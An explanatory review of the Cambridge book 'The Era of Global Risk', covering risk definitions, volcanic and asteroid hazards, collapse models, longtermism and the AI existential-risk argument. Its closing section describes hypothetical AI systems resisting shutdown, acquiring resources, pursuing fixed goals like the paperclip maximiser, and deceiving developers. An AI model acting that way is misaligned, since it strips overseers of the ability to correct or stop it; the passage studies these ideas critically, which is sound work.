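# The Era of Global Risk: the Cambridge introduction to existential risk studies

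## What the book is and how it explains global risk

*The Era of Global Risk* is a collection of ten chapters on dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, cause civilisation to collapse or drive humans extinct. Open Book Publishers published it in August 2023, in print and as a free download. The four editors, SJ Beard, Martin Rees, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas, came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre founded in 2012. Rees is an astronomer, Richards an engineer, and Rios Rojas a molecular biologist who moved into public policy. Beard managed CSER's academic programme.

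The book came out of a research programme called *A Science of Global Risk*. The programme responded to a gap in research: many people study climate change or nuclear war, but few study such dangers together, although they are unlikely to arrive one at a time. In December 2019 the Templeton World Charity Foundation began a three-year grant of $1,606,435 for the work, with Rees as director. The programme's description included plans for two books. CSER also planned a conference for April 2020, but postponed it because of the pandemic and held the *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020* online that November. The conference's subtitle referred to *Our Final Century*, the 2003 book in which Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Several of the conference panels became chapters of the book, which was published in 2023. A companion volume of research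 texts, *An Anthology of Global Risk*, followed in 2024.

Five chapters deal with how to study risk, covering its history, models of social collapse, the governance of science, global justice, and the inclusion of disabled and marginalised people. The other five each cover one source of danger: natural disasters, environmental breakdown, biotechnology, advanced AI, and military AI. Most of the authors had some tie to CSER, but the editors present the chapters as personal accounts, and the authors do not share a single definition of catastrophe.

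The editors call the book the first interdisciplinary survey of its subject since *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. That is fair if a survey needs many authors from many disciplines. Single authors had written about much of the same material between the two collections. *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, the opening chapter (Beard and Rachel Bronson, 2023), refers readers to two of these single-author books, Bryan Walsh's *End Times* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

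### From global risk to extinction

Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in the *Introduction*, arrange the field's terms as a ladder, with worse outcomes further down:

- *Global risk*, in the World Economic Forum's definition, is the possibility of an event that would do significant harm to several countries or industries.
- *Extreme risk* is global risk with extreme amounts of harm, enough to push global systems out of their normal operating range.
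- *Global catastrophic risk* needs at least one of three features: a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and companies together cannot control; significant harm on a global scale, such as a large and sudden fall in population; or the failure of critical global systems.
- *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a desirable future.
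- *Extinction risk* is the risk that no humans survive. The editors suggest keeping it apart from existential risk, though many writers run the two together.

The reason for that last separation is that extinction is a physical event that anyone could in principle verify. Saying that humanity has survived but lost its potential depends on a view about which futures are desirable, and people disagree about that.

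"A large and sudden fall in population" is vague, and researchers have set very different thresholds for it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, chose 10% of the world's people. The climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues used 25% in 2022 and called losses of 10% "decimation risk". Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke, who wrote the book's chapter on military AI, use a threshold of one million deaths.

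Suppose a disaster kills 100 million people in a year, or 1.25% of a world population of eight billion. That would be a horror with few precedents, but whether it counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. The death toll is a hundred times the one-million threshold, but only an eighth of the 800 million deaths required under the 10% rule and a twentieth of the two billion required under the 25% rule. Because the highest threshold is 2,000 times the lowest, two researchers could agree on every fact about a danger and still give very different odds of a "global catastrophe" from it.

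The same disaster would also count under the editors' definition, whatever percentage of people it killed, if it overwhelmed every government's response or broke the world's food trade. It would not be an extinction, because 7.9 billion people would still be alive, and it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover what they had lost.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

None of these definitions explains why some events become catastrophes and others do not. For that the book borrows from disaster research. Lara Mani, Doug Erwin and Lindley Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, write the relation as a product:

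Hazard × Vulnerability (× Exposure) = Risk

The hazard is the harmful event, including its strength and frequency. Exposure is the people and systems in its path, and vulnerability is the weakness that lets the event damage them. Mani and her co-authors describe the equation as crude. It has no units, and it leaves out how coping with one disaster weakens a society's ability to cope with the next. It is useful because it multiplies the three factors, so halving vulnerability halves the risk even if the hazard stays the same.

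Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815 at magnitude 7, one step below a "super-eruption". Most of the harm far from the mountain came from the about 30 megatons of sulphur it released. The sulphur gas mixed with water in the upper atmosphere and formed droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflected sunlight back into space. Europe's summer of 1816 was 1–2 °C colder than normal. An eruption can hurt people on another continent because cold summers spoil harvests.

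From ice cores and the geological record, Mani and colleagues put the interval between eruptions of this size at perhaps 625 years, which makes the chance of one this century about one in six. (The chapter prints the rate as 1.16 eruptions per thousand years. An interval of 625 years needs 1.6, and the one-in-six figure fits only that.)

Even if this rate has not changed since 1815, so that the hazard is constant, the risk can rise because exposure and vulnerability have changed. Roughly eight times as many people now need food from the harvests that a volcanic winter would hit. Many of them are also more vulnerable because their food and fuel travel long distances through a limited number of ports and shipping lanes, and this trade depends on power grids and undersea cables. A bad harvest in one exporting region can raise prices for people who never felt the cold.

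Mani and colleagues think the hazard is also getting worse. Melting ice takes weight off some volcanoes, which can help magma rise, and changes in atmospheric circulation would strengthen the cooling after a tropical eruption. They conclude that another eruption like Tambora's could cool the globe by up to 3.2 °C. That figure looks wrong, though their argument from exposure and vulnerability does not depend on it. It comes from adding 60%, the largest increase in their modelling source, to 2 °C, the top of the European range for 1816. The 2 °C is for one region's summer and is not a global average.

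If vulnerability matters this much, the size of an eruption is a poor guide to its danger. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole (2021) argue that researchers had wrongly assumed that global risk rises in step with the size of an eruption. Critical infrastructure now clusters close to active volcanoes. They identified seven "pinch points", including areas around Taiwan and the Mediterranean, where eruptions as small as magnitude 3 might set off a chain of failures across trade and communications. The 2023 chapter illustrates such a chain with the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021 (the chapter has 2020), at an estimated cost to world trade of $6–10 billion a week. That is a large loss, but it falls far short of a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above. Mani and her co-authors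 have no case of a small eruption that brought down a global system.

Some of the evidence in their chapter counts against the view that the world has become more fragile. In an average year disasters cause about 0.1% of deaths worldwide, and resilience to the smaller ones seems to be improving. Trade routes that spread a shortage can also carry grain to a region whose harvest has failed, which was much harder in 1816. The chapter gives plausible reasons why the world might be more vulnerable to an eruption like Tambora's than it was two centuries ago, but it doesn't measure whether they outweigh these improvements. The eruption record alone is clearly not enough to estimate the risk.

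Asteroids are a clearer example, since nothing people build on Earth changes how often they arrive. In 1908 an object about 40 metres across exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and devastated more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest, where hardly anyone lived. In 2013 a smaller object exploded over Chelyabinsk, a populated part of Russia, damaging more than 7,000 buildings and injuring about 1,400 people, mostly with flying glass. The Chelyabinsk blast was weaker but injured far more people because there were more people and windows beneath it.

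Work on asteroids also shows what attention to a risk can achieve. Astronomers have found over 97% of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, the size at which an impact might be a global catastrophe. In 2022 NASA carried out a first test of deflection by crashing a probe into a small asteroid moon, which shortened the moon's orbit by 32 minutes. NASA's planetary defence office had a budget of about $150 million a year. Volcanoes get no comparable effort, and instruments on the ground have monitored only 27% of eruptions. Yet by the chapter's figures a magnitude 7 eruption is over a thousand times more likely than the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, which happens about once in 700,000 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger from volcanoes, because Tambora was a magnitude 7 eruption and civilisation survived it. Still, the asteroid impact would have to be far worse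 than the eruption to justify the difference in spending.

This is why the book uses the term *risk drivers*. In the *Afterword* (2023), Beard describes a move away from separate "risks", each with its own causes, towards the connected factors that raise one overall level of risk. Climate change, for instance, can damage crops, strengthen the cooling after an eruption and use up a government's capacity to respond to anything else. A list that treats climate change and volcanoes as separate risks will miss most of these effects. However, drivers are harder to rank. If a famine happens only when an eruption, a warmer climate and a fragile grain trade coincide, there is no obvious way to decide how much each contributed.

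### Where fragility comes from

Because the book's account of risk relies so heavily on vulnerability, it needs to explain how societies become vulnerable. In the second chapter, *Theories and Models*, Sabin Roman (2023) looks for an explanation in the long literature on collapse. Roman follows the anthropologist Joseph Tainter in defining collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Its signs include the disappearance of central control, specialised work, trade and monumental building.

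Many theories of societal collapse blame an external cause, such as exhausted soil, drought, invaders or an earthquake. Roman objects that societies usually survive many such shocks before the one that supposedly destroys them. Earthquakes had struck the Minoans before, and Rome had been fighting on its frontiers for centuries. Blaming the last shock is cherry-picking unless one can say what had changed by then.

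Other theories attribute collapse to causes inside the society. The historian Ibn Khaldun, writing in 1377, thought that social solidarity is strong in a young state and fades as its rulers grow remote, until a more united group from the state's edge takes over. Arnold Toynbee described a "creative minority" that solves a society's problems, runs out of ideas and then rules by force. Roman prefers these theories because they at least locate the mechanism in the society. But class conflict and bad elites are also permanent features of history, so these theories have the same trouble explaining why a society collapses when it does.

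The objection works against lazy explanations but is weaker as a general rule. A society that has survived ten ordinary droughts might not survive one five times as long. Roman makes an exception for disasters big enough to destroy a whole social system, such as the one at Pompeii, but doubts that they often reach far enough to cause a widespread collapse.

Roman's own preference is for feedback: several causes that act on one another over time. The simplest example joins the ideas of Thomas Malthus, who wrote on population in 1798, with those of the twentieth-century economist Ester Boserup. It runs like this:

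1. Population grows, and the food available to each person shrinks.
2. Scarcity pushes population back down. Left alone, this loop is *balancing*: growth brings on its own correction, and a large overshoot can bring a sharp fall.
3. Boserup adds a second loop. More mouths to feed give people a reason to improve their methods, as the Maya did with terraces, raised fields and reservoirs. Better methods produce more food, and more food supports more people. This loop is *reinforcing*.
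4. The second loop tires. More intensive farming gets more food from each field but less from each hour of work, so every further gain costs more labour than the last.

Boserup's loop can hold off Malthus's for decades, but over centuries it may only postpone the correction if the land has a limit. Roman presents this as a diagram of arrows marked plus or minus, with no equations, so it shows the direction of each effect but not its size or speed.

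Tainter extended the fourth step from farming to problem-solving in general. A society meets each new problem by adding officials, specialists and institutions, which it then has to keep paying for. Rome's early conquests were so profitable that it stopped taxing its citizens. Later conquests brought in less than they cost to hold, and the state covered the gap by putting less silver in its coins. At an advanced stage, a society spends most of its resources maintaining old solutions and has little left for new threats, so almost any shock can bring it down. Tainter's account adds something the volcano argument lacks, a description of how vulnerability builds up inside a society even when the hazards outside don't change.

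It does not say when the shock will come. One way to get a date is to ignore mechanism altogether. The astrophysicist J. R. Gott reasoned that if we have no grounds for thinking we live at a special moment, then we are probably somewhere in the middle 95% of humanity's total lifespan. Call the time elapsed so far $t$. If $t$ is 2.5% of the total, the time remaining is $39t$; if it is 97.5%, the time remaining is $t/39$. So, with 95% confidence,

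$$\frac{t}{39} < \text{time remaining} < 39t.$$

If $t$ is about 200,000 years, humanity has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. Roman finds this estimate nearly useless because the range covers three orders of magnitude, and because the assumption that we live at an unremarkable time is hard to accept after two centuries of rapid change in population and technology.

Models with equations can do more, mostly by letting researchers test what would happen under different conditions. Roman and Erika Palmer built one of the Western Roman Empire from 500 BCE to 500 CE, in which army size, territory and coinage affect one another. According to CSER's 2020 summary, the best way to prevent decline was to stop debasing the coins and to shrink both army and territory in the reign of Marcus Aurelius. The best-known model of modern society is World3, from the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*,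 with 16 changing quantities, such as population, pollution and arable land, and 80 fixed parameters. Two of its three main scenarios end in economic and population decline during this century. The third levels off, but only with drastic limits on pollution and population growth. Economists criticized the study harshly. Later comparisons found that its standard run had matched the historical data well, but the curves were still mostly rising over that period, so the match is only a weak test of whether they will fall.

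Roman acknowledges that a large model has so many adjustable parts that many versions of it can reproduce the same past, and that building one may turn into a "very sophisticated curve-fitting exercise". Tainter, whose theory Roman relies on most, thinks quantitative models cannot capture a society's complexity at all. Roman sides with Peter Turchin, who argues that fields mature once they use mathematics, and that verbal reasoning misleads people about systems with feedback and delays. Given the current state of modelling, Tainter and Turchin can both be right. A model can show which feedback loops make a society fragile and, if the loops are drawn correctly, which policies would ease the strain, but it cannot predict the decade of a collapse or the event that will trigger it.

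People trying to prevent a catastrophe have never had that kind of forecast, and Beard and Bronson look at how they worked without one over the past 75 years. Their best example is nuclear winter, the hypothesis from the early 1980s that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and destroy harvests worldwide. The modelling was primitive even for its time, and Carl Sagan took the idea to a popular Sunday magazine before the scientific paper was out. Mikhail Gorbachev later credited Sagan with a major influence on ending proliferation. It is hard to know how much of the disarmament that followed was due to the scientists, because the Cold War was ending at the same time. Beard and Bronson conclude that researchers should model extreme scenarios instead of waiting to observe them, publish what they find, keep repeating the basic warnings and work with public movements, including at times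 those that practise civil disobedience. They also admit that the public wants exact odds and dates that the science cannot supply, and that some researchers have answered anyway, with claims that later events did not bear out. They think few in the field have faced this problem squarely.

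## How the book differs from longtermist approaches

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began using the word in 2017. Many longtermists rely on an earlier argument by Nick Bostrom that the size of the future makes it important not to lose it.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes $10^{16}$ future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then save an expected

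$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or 100 million. Settling space would make the total far larger. Bostrom had drawn the practical conclusion in *Existential Risks* (2002): as a rule of thumb, people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Ord brought the case to a wide audience in *The Precipice* (2020), and put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

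Bostrom's multiplication depends on what happens in later centuries, as the philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century carries the same risk $r$, and each century that humanity survives is worth $v$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

At Ord's estimate of one in six, that is only $5v$. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises it to $6v$, a gain of one century's value. The numbers become enormous again only if the risk later falls very low and stays there. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could reach lasting safety afterwards.

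Even by longtermist reasoning, removing one hazard is worth much less if society keeps producing new ones. The largest gains would come from lasting changes in how societies handle danger, which is close to the subject of the Cambridge book.

### Beard's three waves

In the afterword, Beard sorts this century's research into waves. Researchers in the first wave, during the 2000s, often shared commitments to utilitarianism, transhumanism and Bayesian reasoning, which together suit Bostrom's argument well. Utilitarianism judges actions by the total well-being they produce, so future lives add to the total. Transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology, makes the possible future vast. Bayesian reasoning expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, so researchers can assign a probability even to an event that has never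 happened.

The second wave came in the 2010s, when donors paid for new centres, including CSER, and researchers relaxed the founding assumptions to reach a wider audience. Beard uses "third wave" for recent work that studies risk as a product of complex systems and starts from varied assumptions, and places the book's main themes in this wave.

Longtermism's place is less clear, because the afterword does not assign it to a wave. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a 2020 history by Beard and Torres reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, traces the second wave to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. This is hard to reconcile with the afterword, because longtermism is a demanding ethical view and the afterword describes the second wave as having much weaker assumptions than the first. The waves are probably best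 understood as loose tendencies.

The people overlap too. Beard asks colleagues to take the long view of "our own long-termism", which at least suggests that the field still plans for the distant future. Rees's preface ends with an appeal to be "good ancestors". Natalie Jones, who wrote the book's chapter on global justice, also co-wrote the anthology's chapter on representing future generations in British policy-making. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review of the field, thanks people at the UN's disaster-reduction office and at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance for help with the draft. *The Era of Global Risk* plainly shows concern for the future, but it differs from longtermism over why catastrophe matters, what causes it and who should prevent it.

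### Why catastrophe matters, and what counts as one

Beard and the other editors leave most of the ethics aside. They mention that philosophers have defended a duty to reduce existential risks on utilitarian, idealist, agent-centred and social-contract grounds, but rely on the simpler claim that most people, given the choice, would want to protect themselves and others. They also think the danger is high enough to affect many people now alive.

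Someone who has never thought about the year 3000 can still want protection from global catastrophes, but this reason changes what the work should aim at. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction ends humanity's future. For someone who counts only people alive today, the difference between peace and the 99% war is far greater. In a world of eight billion, that war kills 7.92 billion people, and extinction kills another 80 million. Wanting protection is therefore a strong reason to prevent global catastrophes, but only a slightly stronger reason to prevent extinction.

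Ord doesn't rely only on the number of future people either. In *The Precipice* he also appeals to the interests of people alive today, what we owe past generations, the virtues a civilisation ought to have, and the possibility that humans are the only intelligent life in the universe. Rejecting utilitarianism is therefore not enough to answer his case.

The disagreement is sharper over what counts as a loss. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects to Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently keeps humanity from "technological maturity". Technological maturity means roughly the greatest achievable control over nature and the greatest achievable economic output. Kemp applies the definition to the idea that a finite planet limits growth. If the idea is right, economies that keep growing may collapse. If governments prevent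 the collapse by permanently limiting growth, humanity never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom's definition counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes, although in the second everyone might live a long and comfortable life.

Ord defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves people to work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection", a worldwide discussion that might take centuries. Kemp calls this a paradox, since people would have to protect something they cannot define until they have protected it. It is less of a paradox than it sounds, because people can keep their options open without knowing which they will choose, and extinction would remove all of them. But Kemp has a good point about anything short of extinction. Nobody can say whether a stable civilisation with little growth has lost its potential or fulfilled it unless they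 take a side on what that potential is, which is why the editors keep extinction risk separate.

### Injustice and elites

Much early research focused on individuals and small groups as the causes of catastrophe. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, finds this emphasis in Rees, Bostrom and Ord. "Error" means accidents, such as a modified virus escaping from a laboratory, and "terror" means deliberate attacks by groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect of the 1990s. Jones accepts that both matter, but argues that economic, legal and political systems shape what individuals can do and what they gain by it.

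Her example is climate change. From 1751 to 2017 the United States produced about 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, while India, Africa and South America produced about 3% each. Poorer countries are generally more vulnerable to the effects and have less money to adapt. Ord describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices, which leaves out these differences.

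Jones then shows how international rules hinder a solution. Foreign investors can bring legal claims against carbon taxes or refusals of fossil-fuel permits, and poor countries have little money to fight these claims. By 2018 developing countries were spending on average more than 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, and many have to borrow again after a climate disaster. Patents make clean technology harder to import. Jones concludes that rich governments delayed action for everyone by treating fairness as an obstacle.

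That is plausible, but the history she tells gives it mixed support. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for industrialised countries, in line with their greater responsibility. It ran into trouble as emissions grew in countries it exempted, such as China and Brazil, and the 2015 Paris Agreement called for pledges from every country. Fairness may be necessary for a global agreement, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Climate change also suits the argument unusually well, because its causes are spread across whole economies. Unequal access to vaccines might determine who dies in a pandemic, but it wouldn't explain why a virus escaped. Jones calls for more research on how far the argument extends to nuclear weapons, biotechnology, volcanoes and AI.

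Kemp calls climate change a "tragedy of the elite", whereas economists often describe it as a tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take a little too much from a shared resource. Between 1990 and 2015 the richest 1% of people accounted for 15% of cumulative emissions and the richest 10% for 52%. Fossil-fuel companies also paid for campaigns to discredit climate science and delay policy. Kemp sees hope in this, because a few powerful culprits should be easier to target than billions of consumers.

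The emissions figures only partly support him. The richest 10% are more than 700 million people, many of them ordinary earners in rich countries, and 85% of emissions came from outside the top 1%. The evidence of obstruction is stronger, but if a few companies could delay climate policy for three decades, their small number does not necessarily make them easy targets.

Kemp extended the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. According to Keating's *Change or collapse* (2025), Kemp thinks that people are fundamentally egalitarian and that rich, status-obsessed elites lead their societies to collapse. The Burlington Gazette reports that he also claims past collapses often improved ordinary people's lives. He expects a collapse today to be much worse because the world is so interconnected.

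Sabin Roman objects that theories blaming bad elites don't explain when a collapse happens, and the same objection applies here. Kemp also told an interviewer that nobody can say when doomsday will come but that "self-termination is most likely". This is also a long-range forecast, though less precise than the ones he criticises in Ord's work.

### Governing science from within

Bostrom has looked to governments for protection from new technology. In a 2019 paper he compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or tolerable, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. He thinks one of the few ways to survive such an invention would be much stronger surveillance and global government, though he concedes that this might not be desirable overall.

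In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) objects to the assumption that the state must either control science from outside or leave it alone. Teachers, professional bodies, funders and laboratory heads also steer research. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues asked others to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, although no one had shown any harm. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines, which became the basis for much of the regulation that followed.

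Sundaram treats Asilomar as an imperfect model. The participants included about 150 molecular biologists and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram draws a more everyday example from interviews with members of community biology laboratories, often called "do-it-yourself" biologists. Some of these laboratories screen applicants, require people to work in groups and make a code of ethics a condition of membership.

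The biotechnology chapter, *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* (Warmbrod, Leins and Connell, 2023), shows why specialist knowledge matters. It discusses "gain-of-function" research, a loose term for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous than its natural form. Scientists cannot reliably predict what a mutation will do. They can also change a virus without editing it, by passing it repeatedly through cells or animals and letting it evolve. The resulting virus may spread more easily, cause milder disease or show no measurable change.

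A regulator therefore cannot ban only the experiments that will produce a dangerous virus, because often nobody knows in advance which those are. A ban on every experiment that might produce one would stop much ordinary research on disease and treatments. Warmbrod and colleagues prefer careful risk assessment, suitable safety measures, and new controls on technologies that make directed evolution easier.

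Professional norms can make most scientists more careful, but they are unlikely to restrain someone who works alone or wants to cause harm. One such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe with the kind of technology Bostrom calls a black ball. Sundaram is right that laws work badly without a culture that supports them. She also wants formal rules, so she and Bostrom disagree largely about how much to rely on norms and how much on rules.

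### Inclusion as a safety measure

*We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023) starts with a school drama exercise about a house fire. In every scene, the students had someone rescue the blind character. But smoke and failed lights would make eyesight nearly useless, and a blind person used to moving around without it might be the best guide to the door.

As a rule of thumb, a natural disaster injures three people for each one it kills, and a war injures nine. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, those ratios would leave between a third and all of the survivors injured. Recovery would depend heavily on whether disabled people could work, travel and lead, so Wells-Jensen and Beard recommend designing for them in advance. For instance, controls that people can identify by touch help everyone when the lights go out.

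The injury ratios vary widely, as Wells-Jensen and Beard acknowledge, and would be a poor guide to a famine after a volcanic winter. The chapter also cites research that groups with diverse views make better forecasts. That research supports including more kinds of people, but it does not show that disabled people forecast better than others, which nobody seems to have tested. The practical argument about design is stronger, because it depends only on a disaster being likely to disable many people and break the systems everyone relies on.

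The approaches also differ in their values. Transhumanists hope to improve people's innate abilities, and some disabled people fear that this treats their lives as defects to remove. Wells-Jensen and Beard prefer to change society so that more people can use the abilities they have. A future in which everyone is enhanced could look like fulfilled potential to a transhumanist but a loss of human diversity to Wells-Jensen and Beard.

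### What to fund first

A longtermist can accept much of this and still object that it does not tell a donor where to spend the next million dollars. If injustice, fragile trade, weak institutions and exclusion all raise the risk, almost any good cause might count as reducing it. Ord at least ranks the risks, putting the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

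Ord warns that any of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. But even if the AI estimate were lowered to 1 in 30 and the climate change estimate raised to 3 in 1,000, AI would still be about eleven times more dangerous. The uncertainty Ord admits doesn't change the ranking, so critics have to show that something is wrong with the estimates themselves.

Kemp tries to do this for climate change. He argues that Ord mainly asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which is different from asking whether it could help cause extinction. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of breakdown but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was already suffering from war and inequality. Someone looking only at the direct effects of drought would not have predicted that difference.

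Ord does allow for indirect effects. He calls conditions that raise the chance of catastrophe from other causes "risk factors", which is close to the book's idea of a risk driver. He judges that great-power war adds more risk than most of the individual hazards he considers. But if climate change makes such a war more likely, it is unclear whether his 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change includes that effect.

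In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a more general objection. They call the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach", and find that it rests on transhumanism, a utilitarianism that adds up well-being, and a strong form of longtermism. Few people hold all three views, yet these views affect which outcomes count as catastrophes and so what the estimates measure. In the version that the anthology reprints, Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers will recommend measures that do more harm than good. The worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses is a worrying example. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, learn from disaster and climate research, and make the field's judgements more democratic.

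This is a good reason not to treat Ord's numbers as measurements, but it doesn't remove the need to compare risks. A foundation that funds vaccine research over AI safety has made a judgement about the odds and the benefits, even if nobody writes it down. Democratic discussion can help decide which losses matter most, but it can't establish how likely a virus is to escape from a laboratory.

The book's approach suggests choosing measures that help against several dangers or are worth taking anyway. Kemp cites an estimate that particles from burning fossil fuels caused 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. Burning less fossil fuel would therefore be worthwhile even if Ord's climate figure were exactly right. A longtermist could reply that governments and companies already spend heavily on clean energy, so an extra million dollars would do more in a neglected field. Emergency food production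 would satisfy both sides, because few donors pay for it and it could keep people alive after a large eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

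## The case for AI as an existential risk

Ord estimated that AI was by far the most dangerous risk on his list. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the book's ninth chapter, by John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone (2023), traces the history of the reasoning behind this kind of worry. Its central idea is alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a given person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

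The chapter divides the history of the idea into three periods. Until about 2000 the subject was mostly speculation. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which could set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that such an explosion might end in human extinction, while Ray Kurzweil looked forward to the explosion and predicted it for 2045. Rees placed both men on or beyond the "visionary fringe". In the second period Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom made the worry more formal by modelling advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. The third period began soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, was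 succeeding at one task after another, and researchers could now run experiments on the kind of system that might become dangerous.

### The classic argument and its critics

Burden and colleagues compress the argument, as it stood in 2014, into three steps:

1. AI will make a sudden jump to a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the rest of the world.
2. Almost any goal it might have would lead to an existential catastrophe.
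3. So building it will lead to catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

The second step relies on two of Bostrom's ideas. His orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips doesn't help, because the system can never be certain it has counted correctly and so always has a reason to build more counting machines.

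Adding an off switch to an AI system is harder than it sounds. If the system places too little value on being switched off, it will resist, and if it places too much, it will try to make people switch it off. Designers could try to make it indifferent to being switched off, but then it has a reason to take large risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever the result is poor.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts the sudden jump because a slightly worse version usually comes before any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for sudden technological leaps and found few. Burden and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't need a jump, because researchers have described plausible ways for gradual progress to end just as badly. They are right, but the original argument relied on the jump to explain why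 nobody would have time to correct a mistake. Anyone making the argument without it has to explain why people would keep deploying systems they had already seen go wrong. The chapter's main explanation is competition, since a company or country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't.

Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI will be a single agent. He expects many separate services, each with a bounded task and resources, which people could combine to do almost anything. Burden and colleagues agree that such services would be safer, but expect general agents to outcompete them commercially. One of their reasons comes from the researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts.

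That reason now looks weaker for software. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, discusses it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but they can share a month-long project, and they almost always divide up a project that takes years. Cotra doubts that dividing up work will go perfectly for AI, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Even so, teams of AI agents with narrow jobs may manage much larger projects than Ngo's argument suggests.

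Another doubt is whether a very capable system must steadily pursue a goal. Humans often act out of anger or sadness and don't obviously maximise anything. The chapter again gives a commercial answer. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues that a system that can act, for instance by trading shares, is worth more than one that only gives advice, and that it will learn better because it can choose what to learn from. This is a good reason to expect companies to build agents, but a much weaker reason to expect those agents to pursue one fixed goal regardless of the consequences, as the paperclip machine does.

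Ben Garfinkel objects to the phrase "almost any goal". If an aeroplane has 100 windows, each of which could be open or closed, only one of the $2^{100}$ possible arrangements has every window closed. Airliners still fly that way because engineers don't pick arrangements at random. Likewise, we can't infer much about the goals developers will actually produce from the share of possible AI goals that lead to disaster.

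The next question is how strongly developers will select against dangerous goals. Garfinkel is hopeful for two reasons. If progress is gradual, developers can notice bad behaviour in weaker systems and correct it in later ones. And because understanding what people intend is part of being intelligent, it may be hard to build a highly intelligent system that badly misreads its instructions. Burden and colleagues answer that the ability to deceive could emerge suddenly even if other abilities develop gradually, and that alignment research is proving harder than making AI more capable. They add that "even slightly misaligned, sufficiently powerful systems would be fatal for humanity", but they give no separate argument for this claim, which is close to what Garfinkel disputes.

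The classic conclusion, that catastrophe *will* follow unless designers are very careful, therefore doesn't survive in its original form. After answering the critics, Burden and colleagues claim only that the case remains "at least plausible". But a chain of plausible steps can still have an unlikely conclusion. If an argument has six steps, and each is 60% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is less than 5% likely.

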